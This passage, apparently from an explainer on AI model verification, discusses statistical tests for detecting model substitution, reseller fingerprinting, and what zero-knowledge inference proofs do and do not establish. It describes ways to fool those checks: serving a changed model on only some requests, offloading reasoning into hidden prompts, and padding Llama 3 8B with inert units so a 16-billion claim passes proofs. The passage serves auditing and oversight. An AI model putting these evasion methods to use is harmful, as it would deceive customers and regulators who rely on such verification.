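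Small changes are much harder to detect. Suppose the reference copy begins its reply to some prompt with "Yes" 60% of the time, and the service does so 50% of the time. A tester needs about 385 replies from each to have an 80% chance of noticing the difference. If the service's figure is 59%, the tester needs about 38,000 from each. Using many prompts and comparing whole replies helps, but reduced precision often shifts probabilities only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found reduced precision difficult to detect from text alone. A service can also hide a large change by applying it to only some requests. If it uses the model with the 50% figure for one request in ten and the reference model for the rest, its overall figure is also 59%.

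Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only compare one service with another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this with "shadow" services that resell access to closed models. One service's replies, sold as GPT-5, differed from those of OpenAI's own service on mathematics and science questions. The paper notes that passing the test wouldn't certify a service as faithful. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) likewise builds a reference fingerprint of each claimed model, including GPT and Claude models, before testing a reseller.

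These tests can catch a dishonest reseller, but not OpenAI if it changes the model behind the official service, because the reference would change too. A tester who saved earlier replies could detect a change but couldn't tell which version an inspector had examined. An embedded evaluator could solve this by running the inspected weights on site and publishing a set of replies as a reference. The evaluator could also rerun individual conversations and compare the internal activity. Song notes that such methods need the weights, the full text including hidden prompts, and the random seed, none of which an ordinary customer has.

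### What a valid proof establishes

For the measures in this field, a valid proof is worth most when it comes with a public architecture.

| Measure | What the proof supports | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | The committed weights fill arrays of the stated shapes | Whether all of them affect the output |
| Active parameters | The stated routing rule produced this output | How much work the company's chips really did |
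| Depth | The stated design gives an upper bound for this computation | Unreadable steps outside the proof |
| Functional structure | Two teams studied the same weights, if both used the commitment | What the weights have learned |

Infobae notes that FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its architecture. Anyone who has the architecture can calculate the parameter count and a depth bound, and the proof shows that a model with that architecture produced the reply. Song's system also hides the number of layers, the width and the routing. That suits a company with trade secrets, but an outsider could not calculate either figure exactly from its proofs.

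In principle, a company could avoid this conflict by proving a narrower statement, such as that its committed arrays contain fewer than 5 trillion parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs can cover any statement that a program can check efficiently. Neither FlashProve nor Sable appears to offer a proof that the parameter count is below a given limit.

A proof covers only the computation from the model's input to its output, and another model may have written part of the input. For example, a large model could solve a problem and put the solution in a hidden prompt for a small model to copy out. The proof for the small model would be valid, and its depth bound would be correct, but the large model would have done most of the reasoning. Song excludes content from other models, such as summaries of earlier conversation, from the current version and suggests separate commitments for those models. A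 proof also gives no information about larger models that the company uses only internally.

### An 8-billion-parameter model padded to 16 billion

A company could widen each feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B from 14,336 to 34,816 units by adding units that have no effect on the output. This would raise the parameter count from 8.03 to 16.08 billion. The company could then commit to the padded weights, publish the wider architecture and prove that its replies came from those weights.

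All the proofs are valid, and the figure of 16.08 billion stored parameters is correct. The depth bound is also correct, though slightly loose. Under the hand-calculation rules, the longer sums add two steps per layer, or 64 in total.

The claim that customers are getting the work of a 16-billion-parameter model is false, because the padded network answers exactly like the original. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that, in general, a proof of correct inference doesn't show how much computation the provider did.

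A company that understated its model's size would have more difficulty. If it committed to the original 8-billion-parameter model but answered with a better one that actually used 16 billion, the two would eventually pick different tokens, and under an exact-match rule the company couldn't prove that those replies came from the committed model. Proofs are therefore more useful to a regulator who suspects that a model exceeds a size limit than to a customer who suspects that it is smaller than advertised.

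The customer could add a recall test, which should give the padded model an effective size of around 8 billion parameters. This result wouldn't prove padding, because such tests are often off by a factor of two.
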